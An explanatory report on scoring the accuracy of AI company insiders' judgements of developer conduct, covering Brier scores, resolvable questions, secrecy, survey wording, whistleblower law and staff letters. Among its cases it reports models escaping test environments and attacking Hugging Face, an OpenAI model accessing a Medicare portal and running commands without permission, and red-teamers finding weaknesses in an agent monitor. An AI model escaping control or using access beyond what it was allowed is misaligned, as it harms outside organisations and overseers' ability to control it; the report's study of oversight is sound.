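# How accurately AI company insiders judge risky conduct by AI developers, and how their judgements are collected and combined

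## What is being judged, who can judge it, and how accuracy is scored

People who work at companies that build advanced AI systems know things that outsiders can't see, such as which safety tests the company ran, who raised concerns and how managers responded. Regulators, journalists and board members therefore have good reason to ask staff whether their company takes undue risks. How much weight the answers deserve depends on how often such judgements turn out to be right, which forecasting researchers have standard ways of measuring.

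An employee might believe that her company cut a safety test short to meet a release date, and a board member might ask her for a numerical estimate of how likely it is that someone will be harmed as a result. She knows a good deal about the test, but less about the model's faults and not much about what users will do with the model.

Something close to this happened at OpenAI. According to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), two employees e-mailed top executives that they worried the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible to release the models on time, and the employees said that no new security measures followed. Months later the models broke out of their test environments and attacked the AI start-up Hugging Face and other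 organisations. An OpenAI spokesman told the newspaper that the company took all security concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them.

This may count as a correct prediction by the employees, but in the newspaper's account they voiced a worry without giving a probability. One case also cannot show whether people who voice such worries are usually right. Measuring accuracy requires both warnings that came true and warnings that didn't, and journalists have more reason to write about the first kind.

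### Conduct and capabilities

The board member's question about harm includes several others. One is whether the company cut the test short. That is a question about conduct, which means what a developer does or fails to do in testing, disclosure, security and keeping its commitments. Another is about the model, and is whether it has a dangerous fault that the full test would have exposed. A third is whether the fault will hurt anyone before somebody fixes it, which depends on the outside world.

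Suppose the employee thinks there is a 90% chance that the test was too short, a 10% chance of such a fault if it was, and a 20% chance of harm if the fault is there. Multiplying these gives a 1.8% chance of harm from such a fault. She can be nearly certain of the misconduct and still be right to think harm unlikely. If no harm comes, the board learns almost nothing about whether she was right about the test. Similarly, at OpenAI, poor monitoring of a weaker model might have led to no incident.

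*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes independent audits of the leading AI companies and, for a related reason, wants auditors to examine whole organisations. It argues that risk comes from digital systems, computing hardware and governance practices acting together, and that a model can do harm even if the company never releases it. An auditor who tests only one component may wrongly conclude that the whole organisation is sound.

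### What insiders and outside experts can see

An insider is a current or former employee, a contractor or an embedded evaluator who has non-public knowledge of an AI developer. An outside expert is a knowledgeable person who judges a developer from public material or what the company discloses.

Outside experts can read a company's published safety policies and test results. But as Brundage and colleagues point out, they usually cannot learn the precise conditions under which the company ran a test, whether its conclusions hold more widely, or whether the company softened or withheld bad findings. Judging the shortened test depends almost entirely on these facts. Outsiders can still discover some problems without working at the company. In July 2026, researchers at the security firm Hacktron told OpenAI that they had found a way into its systems that could have let them read employees' internal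 messages.

Insiders have access to information about the company's conduct, but none of them sees all of it. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) describes a common scheme for dividing responsibility for risk. Product teams own the risk in what they build, specialists such as compliance staff support and challenge them, and internal auditors check the arrangement independently and report to the board. An engineer may know that a test stopped early but not whether another team repeated it. A director may know neither, and Schuett argues that internal audit could give boards a more accurate picture of the risk. Senior executives may also lack a detailed view. OpenAI employees told The New York Times that the company's chief executive was not closely involved in security.

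Insiders also have something at stake. Brundage and colleagues list commercial pressure on safety teams to narrow their tests or sign off early, and groupthink, in which members of a close team keep their doubts to themselves. Both would lead insiders to judge their employer too favourably. A former employee with a grievance could judge it too harshly.

Embedded evaluators are meant to have insiders' access without their stake in the company. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, roughly the same access as its own risk staff, including company laptops, office space and internal tools. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that they cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can demand redactions in narrow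 categories fixed beforehand, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* describes a lower tier of evaluators, including the biosecurity group SecureBio, who need Anthropic's permission to publish.

Some reviewers are hard to classify as either insiders or outsiders. When METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot risk report in 2025, it relied on internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees that Anthropic chose to provide. That makes METR closer to an outside expert with unusually good disclosure. By contrast, a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents. In October 2026, METR reported that they had found several new weaknesses. This finding is consistent with what the two OpenAI employees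 had said about monitoring, but it cannot confirm their account, because the state of the system in October is weak evidence of how the company ran its tests months earlier.

How much of this the public gets to read is still in dispute. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks who said that, as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict editorial control over embedded evaluators' reports. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports. If evaluators can't publish their findings, outside experts may learn little from even very accurate judgements.

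Insiders with similar access also disagree. The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful* relays an investigation by the news site Axios, based on more than 20 interviews with people who know the internal debates at the two companies. Some experts there feel sure that humans can keep control of far more capable systems, while others want to stop training new models for now. These views are mostly about models rather than conduct, but since people with similar access reached opposite conclusions, access alone cannot make a judgement accurate.

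### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

To score a person's judgements, a researcher needs a set of claims, the probability the person gave each one, and whether each one proved true. Calibration is how closely the probabilities match how often the claims prove true. If a person is well calibrated, about 70% of the claims they give a 70% probability will prove true. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to claims that prove true than to claims that prove false.

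The Brier score responds to both. For each claim, take the stated probability p, subtract the outcome y (1 if the claim proves true, 0 if it proves false) and square the difference. The score is the average over all n claims:

B = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who is always certain and always wrong scores 1.

Suppose three employees judge the same twenty claims about their company, for instance that it ran a test it had promised, and ten of the claims are true. Ana gives 80% to ten claims, of which eight are true, and 20% to the other ten, of which two are true. Sixteen of her judgements lean the right way and get a penalty of 0.04 each, and four lean the wrong way and get 0.64 each, so her average score is 0.16. Ben gives every claim 50% and scores 0.25. Carla leans the same way as Ana on every claim but gives 95% and 5% instead of 80%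 and 20%. She gets a penalty of 0.0025 for each of the sixteen judgements that lean the right way and 0.9025 for each of the four that lean the wrong way, so her average score is 0.1825.

| | Probabilities given | Brier score | Part due to miscalibration | Remainder | Chance that a true claim outranks a false one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80% and 20% | 0.16 | 0 | 0.16 | 80% |
| Ben | 50% | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 50% |
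| Carla | 95% and 5% | 0.1825 | 0.0225 | 0.16 | 80% |

The last column measures discrimination (AUROC), which is how often a randomly chosen true claim gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting half. The two middle columns split the Brier score into a calibration term and a refinement term. Carla says 95% where the frequency is 80%, so her calibration term is 0.15², or 0.0225. Because the Brier score mixes calibration and refinement, *Safetywashing* (2024), a paper on AI safety benchmarks, warns against using it as a measure of calibration alone.

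Although Ben is perfectly calibrated, his answers don't help a regulator decide which claims to look into. Carla's answers are much more useful for this, despite her overconfidence. A regulator who knew her record could correct her answers by reading each 95% as 80%, but no such adjustment would make Ben's useful.

Overconfidence can also lead to a poor Brier score despite good discrimination. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) gives an example from a language model, which stated beforehand how likely it was to resolve each of 87 open mathematical conjectures. Its probabilities averaged 62%, but it solved only 9. Its AUROC was 0.714, so its probabilities were fairly good at separating the conjectures it solved from those it didn't, yet its Brier score was 0.351, worse than Ben's.

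### Why honesty pays under the Brier score, and where the score misleads

A proper scoring rule is one under which reporting one's true belief gives the best expected score. The Brier score is such a rule, as *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test of how well language models state their confidence, notes in explaining its choice of measure. The proof is short. If a person believes a claim with probability q and reports p, her expected score is

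q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

Only the term (p − q)² depends on what she reports, and it is zero when p equals q. Someone who believes a claim at 70% expects a score of 0.21 if she reports 70% and about 0.27 if she reports 95%.

Some other scoring rules reward exaggeration. If the penalty were the plain distance between probability and outcome, without the squaring, someone who believed a claim was 70% likely to be true would expect an average penalty of 0.42 for saying so and only 0.30 for claiming certainty. Counting how often someone lands on the right side of 50% treats 51% and 99% as the same answer. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) therefore advises against using that count as a main measure, and recommends reporting calibration and the logarithmic score alongside the Brier score. The logarithmic score is also proper,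 and it penalises misplaced certainty far more heavily, with an infinite penalty for giving 100% to a claim that proves false.

A proper scoring rule gives people an incentive to report what they believe, but it doesn't remove other incentives to distort their answers. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who chose his answers to maximise his chance of coming first rather than to make each one as accurate as possible. An employee who thinks she could lose her job for answering frankly has an even stronger reason to distort her answer.

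The Brier score also gives little credit for foreseeing rare events, which matters a great deal for AI developers because severe harm is presumably rare. A forecaster who knows only that a certain kind of event happens 5% of the time, and says 5% every time, expects a score of 0.0475. That looks much better than Ana's 0.16 but takes no insight. Paleka and colleagues work through a set of 100 questions, half of them coin tosses and half about events with a 5% base rate. Someone who foresees every rare event perfectly but guesses on the coin tosses scores about 0.125. Someone with no insight into the rare events but a modest edge on the coin tosses gets a better score, about 0.1. An insider who could tell which safety lapse would end in disaster might thus rank below a colleague who was good at guessing release dates. Scores are only comparable between people who answered the same questions,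 so the fair test of an insider is how much better she scores than outside experts on those questions.

The list also has to be long. Even if Ana is perfectly calibrated and her claims are independent, six or fewer of her ten 80% claims will come true about one time in eight. Claims about one company are seldom independent, since a single rushed launch can settle several of them at once.

### How much direct evidence there is

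A search of preprints and the open web found no published study that scores real AI company employees on their judgements of developers' conduct, as the table above does for Ana, Ben and Carla.

Public statements by insiders cannot easily fill the gap. Reuters' *‘Time for trial and error is over’* reports the resignation of David Robinson, who spent three and a half years at OpenAI and oversaw safety reports for 12 model launches. He wrote that the company was "failing to achieve the level of care that I believe is needed". OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. Few people can have been better placed to judge, but Robinson gave no probability and named no event that would prove him right or wrong. Turning such statements into questions with checkable answers is a separate task.

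The closest thing to a direct test of insiders' judgement is *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), which collected forecasts from employees at AI companies and compared them with those of academic economists, AI policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the general public. The questions were about the American economy, not about anything the employees' own companies had done. Google once measured the accuracy of an internal prediction market. About a fifth of its employees placed bets in that market, according to Asterisk's *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google*.

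Most of the evidence on accuracy is therefore indirect. It comes from employees in other industries who judged their own organisations, and from AI experts and AI company staff who forecast or estimated other things. To apply the studies of other industries, we have to assume that AI company staff see about as much of their employer's conduct as those workers did, and are about as free to talk about it. The forecasts are useful here if skill in one subject carries over to another, which is doubtful when people are judging their own employer.

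## Turning conduct into questions that can be scored

Before a researcher could score a complaint like David Robinson's, someone would have to turn it into resolvable questions, which a stated source will settle by a stated date under a stated rule. Judgements of conduct range from easy to nearly impossible to put in this form.

A breach of an Australian government website gives examples of both. In June 2026 an internal OpenAI model researching spending on medicines accessed non-public parts of a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance. OpenAI's security team had recorded the access by 12 August, according to the timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September.

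### Six kinds of judgement

Suppose that on 20 August a board member had questioned an OpenAI employee who knew about the access. The employee could have offered any of the judgements below.

| Kind of judgement | Example | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Observed fact | The security team has recorded the access | Company records, or documents that a court or parliament releases |
| Breach of a written rule | The company has missed a reporting deadline it had accepted | The rule and the dates; a regulator or court if the parties disagree |
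| Forecast of an event | OpenAI will tell Services Australia by 31 August | The time stamp on the first message |
| Probability of harm | There is a 2% chance that patients will come to harm through this flaw | An investigation, and then only over many such cases |
| Another person's intention | Managers are stalling to avoid bad publicity | Internal messages or testimony, usually incomplete |
| Moral verdict | Waiting this long is wrong | Nothing |

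Even a question about a plain fact needs a named source for scoring the answers. In an e-mail of 10 September, OpenAI said its review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials. The company's later account, in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. If an employee had said in August that the model took credentials, whether that answer was scored as correct would depend on which account was used.

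It is easier to judge whether a company has broken a written rule when the rule is precise. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that OpenAI has signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires providers to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of becoming aware of it. People could still argue about whether the Medicare access was serious enough, but they could check whether OpenAI met the deadline. OpenAI's own framework for reporting misaligned behaviour by its models, published on 16 September, has no such deadline for incidents that affect third parties. The company intends to publish a first notice "as soon as possible", according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, so nobody can say on which day it would have broken that promise.

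A probability of harm is also a forecast, but it is much harder to check, because the harm may come years later and someone has to trace it back to the company's conduct. If an employee says 2% and nothing happens, that result would have been about as likely if the true figure were 0.1% or 10%. A researcher would need several hundred such judgements to tell whether the harms an insider rates at 2% happen 2% or 4% of the time.

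Intentions are even harder to score. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the gap between discovery and notification to "validating and investigating the facts". An employee might have thought that managers were stalling. Both could be true, since people often have several motives, and they seldom write down the embarrassing ones. A researcher can partly address this by asking about a document instead, for example whether any manager wrote before 10 September that the e-mail should wait. A search of the company's messages could answer that, although it might not reveal the motive.

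The two sides ended up fairly close on the moral question. The Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that OpenAI had taken "way too long". OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that "our response here was not good enough", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). But whether a company apologises under political pressure doesn't prove whether the delay was wrong. A researcher could have asked staff in August whether OpenAI would apologise by the end of October, and scored the answers, but this would have tested how well they predict their employer's public statements rather than their moral judgement.

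### Three events of 2026 as questions

The obvious question about the Medicare breach is whether OpenAI would tell Services Australia by the end of August. Nobody could have put it to staff at large, because the question itself gives away the breach. It would have had to be more general, and could have gone to staff on 1 June, before anything had happened:

"If OpenAI learns between 1 June and 31 August 2026 that one of its models has obtained non-public data from an outside organisation's system without permission, will it notify that organisation within 14 days in every such case?"

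The source would be dated messages from OpenAI and the organisations, as they stand on 31 December 2026. Under the rule, the delay runs from when OpenAI's security team first records the access to when the company sends a message to any address the organisation publishes for such reports. The answer is no, because one late notice is enough for a "no" and at least 29 days passed in the Medicare case.

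Each part of that rule matters. If the limit were 30 days instead of 14, the published timeline could not settle the question, because it shows only that the security team had recorded the access *by* 12 August. The rule must also specify whether the notice counts when it is sent or when it is read. OpenAI's e-mail arrived at 2.42 am on 10 September, and Services Australia's staff first saw it the following afternoon, in a daily check of a public inbox. The time zone can also change the count. Tom's Hardware counts 84 days from the access to the e-mail, apparently by combining the American date of the access, 18 June, with the Australian date of the e-mail. The gap is 83 days in either country's time.

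The terms "non-public data" and "without permission" also need careful definition. OpenAI identified activity on the sites of four Australian agencies. At Services Australia, the model ran commands and retrieved internal files, which is a clear case. At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, the model tried and failed to get round access controls, and the material it downloaded appears to have been public. In the state of Victoria, agents used an exposed access key to query a health reporting system, and OpenAI says it is unclear how much of that information should have been accessible. A question about how many agencies OpenAI's models had breached could therefore have several defensible answers.

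The second event is Anthropic's decision to drop its pause pledge. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it will apply as its models become more capable, had contained a pledge to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0, issued in 2026, no longer did. On 1 January a researcher could have asked Anthropic's staff:

"Will the version of the Responsible Scaling Policy in force on 30 June 2026 still commit Anthropic to pausing development if its safeguards are inadequate, whatever its competitors are doing?"

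The source is the policy on the company's website, and the answer is no. The last phrase is there because a company can weaken a pledge without deleting it, by adding an exception or changing "will" to "aims to". Careful readers may disagree about whether an edited pledge is still the same, so the rule should name people to decide, such as three outside lawyers who compare the two texts and vote.

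Changes of this kind have a dependable source, at least in California. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. If they change it materially, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A developer that fails to comply with its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's Attorney General can seek in court.

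A question about *breaches* of the policy would have missed what Anthropic did, because a company that openly withdraws a promise hasn't broken it. Counting breaches alone would favour companies that promise little. Charlie Bullock and Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI made a similar point about protecting whistleblowers in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), their comments on a draft report for California's governor. They argued that protecting only those who report violations of company policy would discourage companies from adopting strong policies.

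The third event is OpenAI's reported decision to shelve a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. In mid-September, staff could have estimated the chance that OpenAI would make the model available to its ordinary paying customers by 31 October 2026. The answer would come from OpenAI's release notes, and a trial with selected organisations would not count. News that the company had shelved the model would make "no" very likely but would not settle the question early, because the company could still release it.

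A "no" here is not misconduct and may reflect responsible conduct. It also would not show why OpenAI held the model back. A company can delay a release because of a failed safety test, a shortage of computing power or a rival's launch. If a failed test caused the delay, an employee who expected a delay for another reason would score as well as one who foresaw the failure. A researcher interested in safety would have to add a question about the stated reason for the delay or about the test result.

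All three questions are also easier to write now than they would have been beforehand. As worded here, the right or likely answer to each is "no", so somebody who always expects the worst of AI companies would do very well on them. A fair set would include promises that companies kept and releases that went ahead on time, and somebody would have to choose the questions before the answers were known.

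### What secrecy does to the scores

All of this assumes that the answer eventually comes out, but often it won't. Suppose staff judge 100 cases in which their company might have skipped a required test. The company skipped it in 20 cases, but only 10 of those become public. A researcher who relies on public sources will mark 10 cases "yes" and 90 "no". An insider who correctly gave every case a 20% chance will then seem to have overestimated the risk, because only 10% of the cases are marked "yes".

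The damage to the Brier score (the average squared error) is worse than this suggests. The table compares that insider with two colleagues, one who knows exactly what happened in each case and one who underestimates how common the skipping is.

| Insider | Probabilities given | Brier score against what happened | Brier score against what came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows every case | 100% for the 20, 0% for the 80 | 0 | 0.10 |
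| Knows only the overall rate | 20% for all | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Underestimates the rate | 10% for all | 0.17 | 0.09 |

The least accurate of the three gets the best score. The colleague who knows everything does no better than the one who knows only the average, because the researcher counts each of the ten hidden cases as a confident mistake. Hidden cases distort discrimination less. If chance alone decides which cases stay hidden, the colleague who knows everything will still rank a case marked "yes" above a case marked "no" about 94% of the time, against 50% for the other two. When a researcher suspects that much misconduct stays secret, an insider's ranking of cases is a more reliable measure of her skill than her Brier score.

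The Medicare breach shows how easily a wrong answer could be recorded. Suppose a researcher had asked in May whether an OpenAI model would break into a government system during June, and had settled the question from public reports at the end of August. The answer would have been "no", because the public learned of the breach only in late September, although OpenAI already knew about it by the end of August. OpenAI found the breach only because the attack on Hugging Face prompted it to review old training runs. The company is now reviewing its agents' tests as far back as November 2025, so other answers that look settled may change.

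One remedy is to ask for the probability that the company skips the test *and* that this becomes public by a certain date. The correct answer in the example is then 10%, and public sources can settle the question. But the answer depends as much on the insider's view of journalists and leaks as on her view of the company, and a low figure might mean that she expects the company either to behave well or to conceal its misconduct. Another remedy is to correct the results afterwards by dividing the 10% by the share of misconduct that comes to light, but that share is usually unknown. If it were a quarter instead of a half, the same ten public cases would imply 40 skipped tests instead of 20.

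A random audit avoids both difficulties. If an auditor with full access investigates 50 of the 100 cases, chosen at random, about ten will turn out to be skipped tests, showing that the insider's 20% estimate was accurate. The choice must be random because cases that become public through scandal are almost all "yes", while cases a company volunteers are probably mostly "no". Embedded evaluators such as those from METR might do this if they choose the cases themselves.

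SB 53 creates official records but keeps most of them from the public. A developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. These reports are exempt from the state's public records law, as are the reports employees make under SB 53's whistleblower provisions. From 2027 the Office and the Attorney General will publish anonymised, aggregated summaries each year. Researchers could use these to settle questions about the whole industry, such as whether the Office reviewed more than ten incidents, but not questions about a particular company.

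### How wording moves the answers

Two people who believe the same thing can give different answers if a researcher words the question differently. Some of the best evidence comes from AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers. In its 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, it randomly assigned respondents different versions of some questions, so any difference beyond chance between answers to the different versions must come from the wording. AI Impacts' *FAQ* says that experts' predictions are often inconsistent when questions are framed differently, and lists this among the survey's most serious limitations.

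Some changes of wording make little difference to the answers. One group estimated the chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. A second group estimated the chance that this would happen because humans could not control AI systems, and a third the chance that it would happen within 100 years. The median answer was 5% or 10% in every group. This similarity is reassuring but also odd, because the second and third questions cover only part of what the first covers, so consistent respondents should give them equal or lower figures.

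The format of the answer may have a much larger effect. AI Impacts cites a 2023 finding by Karger and colleagues, who gave respondents examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked them to state the risk of extinction as "1 in X". Their answers were nearly six orders of magnitude lower, about the difference between 5% and 1 in 20 million. AI Impacts replies that it knows of only one such result, that someone who meant a tiny fraction of a percent would more naturally enter 0% or 1% than 5%, and that researchers who have thought a great deal about the subject don't give lower figures than those who haven't. These are fair points about a 5% median, but they apply less well to a survey that asks staff about rare disasters at their own company, where the true figure could easily be below 1% and the format could determine what people write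 down.

Researchers who question AI company staff could copy the survey's design by giving randomly chosen groups different wordings and reporting the result for each. With a few dozen respondents, though, each group would be so small that researchers could detect only large effects of wording.

Researchers can misreport answers even when respondents understand the question. This happened in the first report of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a series of surveys in which the Forecasting Research Institute collects experts' forecasts about AI. One question described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030. Panellists predicted what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched reality. The average prediction for the rapid scenario was 23%, which the report first presented as a 23% chance of rapid progress. After readers objected,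 the Institute corrected the text to say that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose that scenario.

The two readings can differ widely. One panellist might be certain that progress will be moderate, but expect 23% of her colleagues to choose "rapid" anyway. Another might see a 23% chance of progress so fast that the whole panel would choose "rapid", and otherwise expect nobody to choose it. Both would answer 23%, even though the first is sure that rapid progress won't happen.

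Questions of this type may appeal to researchers who study AI company staff because they make moral verdicts resolvable. Nobody can check whether a company took undue risks, but researchers can use a later survey to check what share of its staff say it did. An employee who predicts 30% is estimating that share. She may be sure that the company is reckless and that most of her colleagues won't admit it, so it would be wrong to report her answer as "a 30% chance of recklessness".

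### What an insider must believe to have legal protection

Employees who are considering reporting their company to the authorities have to apply a legal test that contains no number. SB 53 forbids developers of the most advanced models to retaliate against a covered employee who reports to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. The employee must have "reasonable cause to believe" that her information discloses either that the company has violated the law's requirements or that a catastrophic risk from its activities creates a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety. Those requirements include following the company's own published framework.

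The text in force on 1 January 2026, as published by FindLaw, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model evades the control of its developer or user, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents count as covered employees.

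The employee from the previous section, who was nearly certain that her company had cut a test short but put the chance of harm at 1.8%, would find this standard hard to apply because the law sets no percentage at which a risk becomes material or a danger substantial. If the harm is a weapon that could kill thousands, 1.8% may be enough. A colleague with the same beliefs might read "substantial" as "more likely than not" and not report it. The number of reports from a company therefore depends partly on how its staff read the statute, and nobody can convert that number into a probability. The part about violations is much easier to judge if the company's framework requires the full test, since she then needs grounds to believe only that the company did not complete it.

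"Reasonable cause" also depends on the grounds for a belief, not on whether it turns out to be true. An employee with good evidence stays protected even if an investigation later clears the company. A lucky guess may not be protected. This makes sense as law, because people would report much less if they could lose their jobs over any mistake. But a court ruling in a whistleblower's favour is therefore little evidence that she was right. An employee who reports through the anonymous internal channel that large developers must provide need only believe "in good faith", which tests her sincerity and requires even less evidence.

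Federal law has a similar but broader test. The Whistleblower Protection Act covers federal employees who reasonably believe that they are disclosing a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". In April 2025 Bullock and Arnold recommended that California use this wording to protect people who report serious dangers that break no law. The legislature adopted the phrase, reversed its adjectives and added the link to catastrophic risk. An employee could report a danger to ten people under the federal wording alone, but under SB 53 she would have to connect it to an incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy $1 billion of property, or show reasonable cause to believe that the company had violated the act.

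A researcher who wants to score such judgements could ask staff whether they think the legal test is met and, separately, what probability they give to a defined event within a defined time. A Brier score can measure the accuracy of the probabilities. The answers about the legal test show each person's threshold for saying it is met, which a regulator would need to know before drawing conclusions from an employee's silence.

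## What AI company staff have said, and how their views were collected

So far, AI company staff have mostly expressed their views by signing statements, giving interviews and answering surveys. They have seldom been asked for probabilities that could be scored for accuracy. This material shows what some insiders think, but how well they represent their colleagues depends on how they were found and who chose to answer.

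### A letter with more than a thousand signatures

The largest collection of staff views is "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter that employees of several AI companies published on 28 July 2026. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) says the letter asks the American government to help build tools for slowing AI development in case that becomes necessary. A copy of the list from the first day, *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), has 1,134 signatories, 867 named and 267 anonymous. Anthropic employed 533 of them, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. The programmer Simon Willison noted on his blog that the total had reached 1,324 by 2 August.

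The signatories range from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to a recruiter at Anthropic and a content producer at Meta. A recruiter is unlikely to know whether a team skipped a safety test.

A regulator also cannot infer from a signature whether the signatory thinks Anthropic behaves responsibly. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praises the letter for saying about as much as it could without losing signatories. The letter calls for groundwork now and leaves any intervention for later, uses the word "pacing" where earlier campaigners had talked of a pause, and does not spell out the threat to human survival. People who disagree about a great deal could therefore sign it. Both Amodei and Jacob Coxon, then a researcher at Anthropic, did so. Six weeks later Coxon resigned, saying that OpenAI and Anthropic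 were "gambling with our lives", according to a New York Times report carried by The Irish Times.

The list also doesn't show what share of staff agree with the letter, because it leaves out both those who read it and disagreed and those who never saw it. Anthropic's employees supplied 47% of the signatures on the first day and Google's 17%, although Google is far larger. Anthropic's staff may be more worried, or the organisers may have known more people there. Staff may also find it easier to sign something that their chief executive has signed.

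The share of staff who signed is known for an earlier letter. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, staff signed a letter demanding that the board resign. A forum comment, *~700 out of ~770 OpenAI employees have signed the letter*, puts the share at about 90%. The rest were too few for their views to change the overall picture much, though some staff may have signed because their colleagues had. An overall share can also hide differences between groups. According to the discussion around the comment, nine of the people who wrote one OpenAI research paper still worked there, and only five of them had signed. Nine people are too few to prove much, but the board would have been wrong to assume that 90% of its researchers agreed with the letter.

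### Interviews and press reports

Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies whether people can keep control of advanced AI systems, interviewed a much smaller group at length. Its website frominside.ai has video interviews with 12 current or former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. According to Palisade's FAQ, as reported in Smartmania's Czech article *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Palisade approached people through its contacts, and those who agreed were mainly people who had something to say. Members of safety teams are over-represented. Palisade recorded 22 interviews and had published 12 of them when the article appeared.

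The speakers appear under their own names, so viewers can easily check who they are, but it is much harder to say whom they represent. The only one from Anthropic is Jeffrey Ladish, who used to work on the company's information security and is now Palisade's executive director. Palisade states in its FAQ that it broadly agrees with Coxon. An organisation with a strong view that recruits through its own contacts will tend to find people who share that view, even if it asks them neutral questions.

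The best-known statements from the series are about AI in general. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of human extinction at about a half. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts it at 10% or more, which he considers absurdly high. Neither figure measures whether a particular company ran its tests properly. Punto Informatico's *Superintelligenza artificiale* reports that Mary Phuong, also of Google DeepMind, tells viewers to distrust what she says because the company pays her. Her warning is fair, but her pay would more plausibly lead her to play down the dangers than to exaggerate them, unless she thinks that frightening claims help to sell AI.

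Journalists also depend on people who are willing to talk. The New York Times based its September 2026 report on accounts from a dozen employees at several companies. Six of the people it spoke to said that some workers were urging top executives to pause development. After Coxon resigned, one Anthropic employee wrote in a group chat about AI risk, "It's what we've all been saying." The employee presumably meant the people they talk to, and members of such a chat are unlikely to be typical of the company. Insiders can misjudge their colleagues' views because they, like outsiders, hear mostly from people who speak up.

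The Axios investigation that found staff divided over whether to stop training new models comes closer to recording a judgement of conduct. Wright (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders*, summarises it as saying that rank-and-file employees had begun to suspect their leaders of caring more about winning the AI race than about safety. Mint's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees raise AI safety concerns* attributes such doubts to "several workers". Doubts from several interviewees don't show how many of the companies' thousands of employees agree. Similar complaints had been reported by March 2024, when Perrigo, in *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought*, described a government-commissioned report which claimed that workers at leading AI companies had significant concerns about safety.

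### Twenty-two whistleblowing cases

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) is a non-profit that supports AI company employees who want to raise concerns. It found more than 70 whistleblowing cases in the technology industry and has published 22 that relate to AI safety or to the leading AI companies. Six involve people who gave their names, including Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, and Frances Haugen, who released internal Facebook documents. The other 16 are anonymous disclosures from March 2025 to February 2026, and most of their allegations concern conduct.

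Many of the anonymous claims are also specific enough to check. According to AIWI's summary, insiders said in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut its safety evaluations of major models from months to days, and that it had tested earlier versions of the models instead of the ones it released. Company records could show whether both claims are true. Another case includes the claim that xAI filed no reports in 2024 with NCMEC, the American clearing house for reports of child sexual abuse material. NCMEC's records could show whether that is true.

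AIWI took its information from press reports, official records and the whistleblowers' own accounts. It invited the whistleblowers to comment but did not contact the companies. The collection therefore does not independently confirm the original reports, and AIWI has probably repeated any mistakes the newspapers made.

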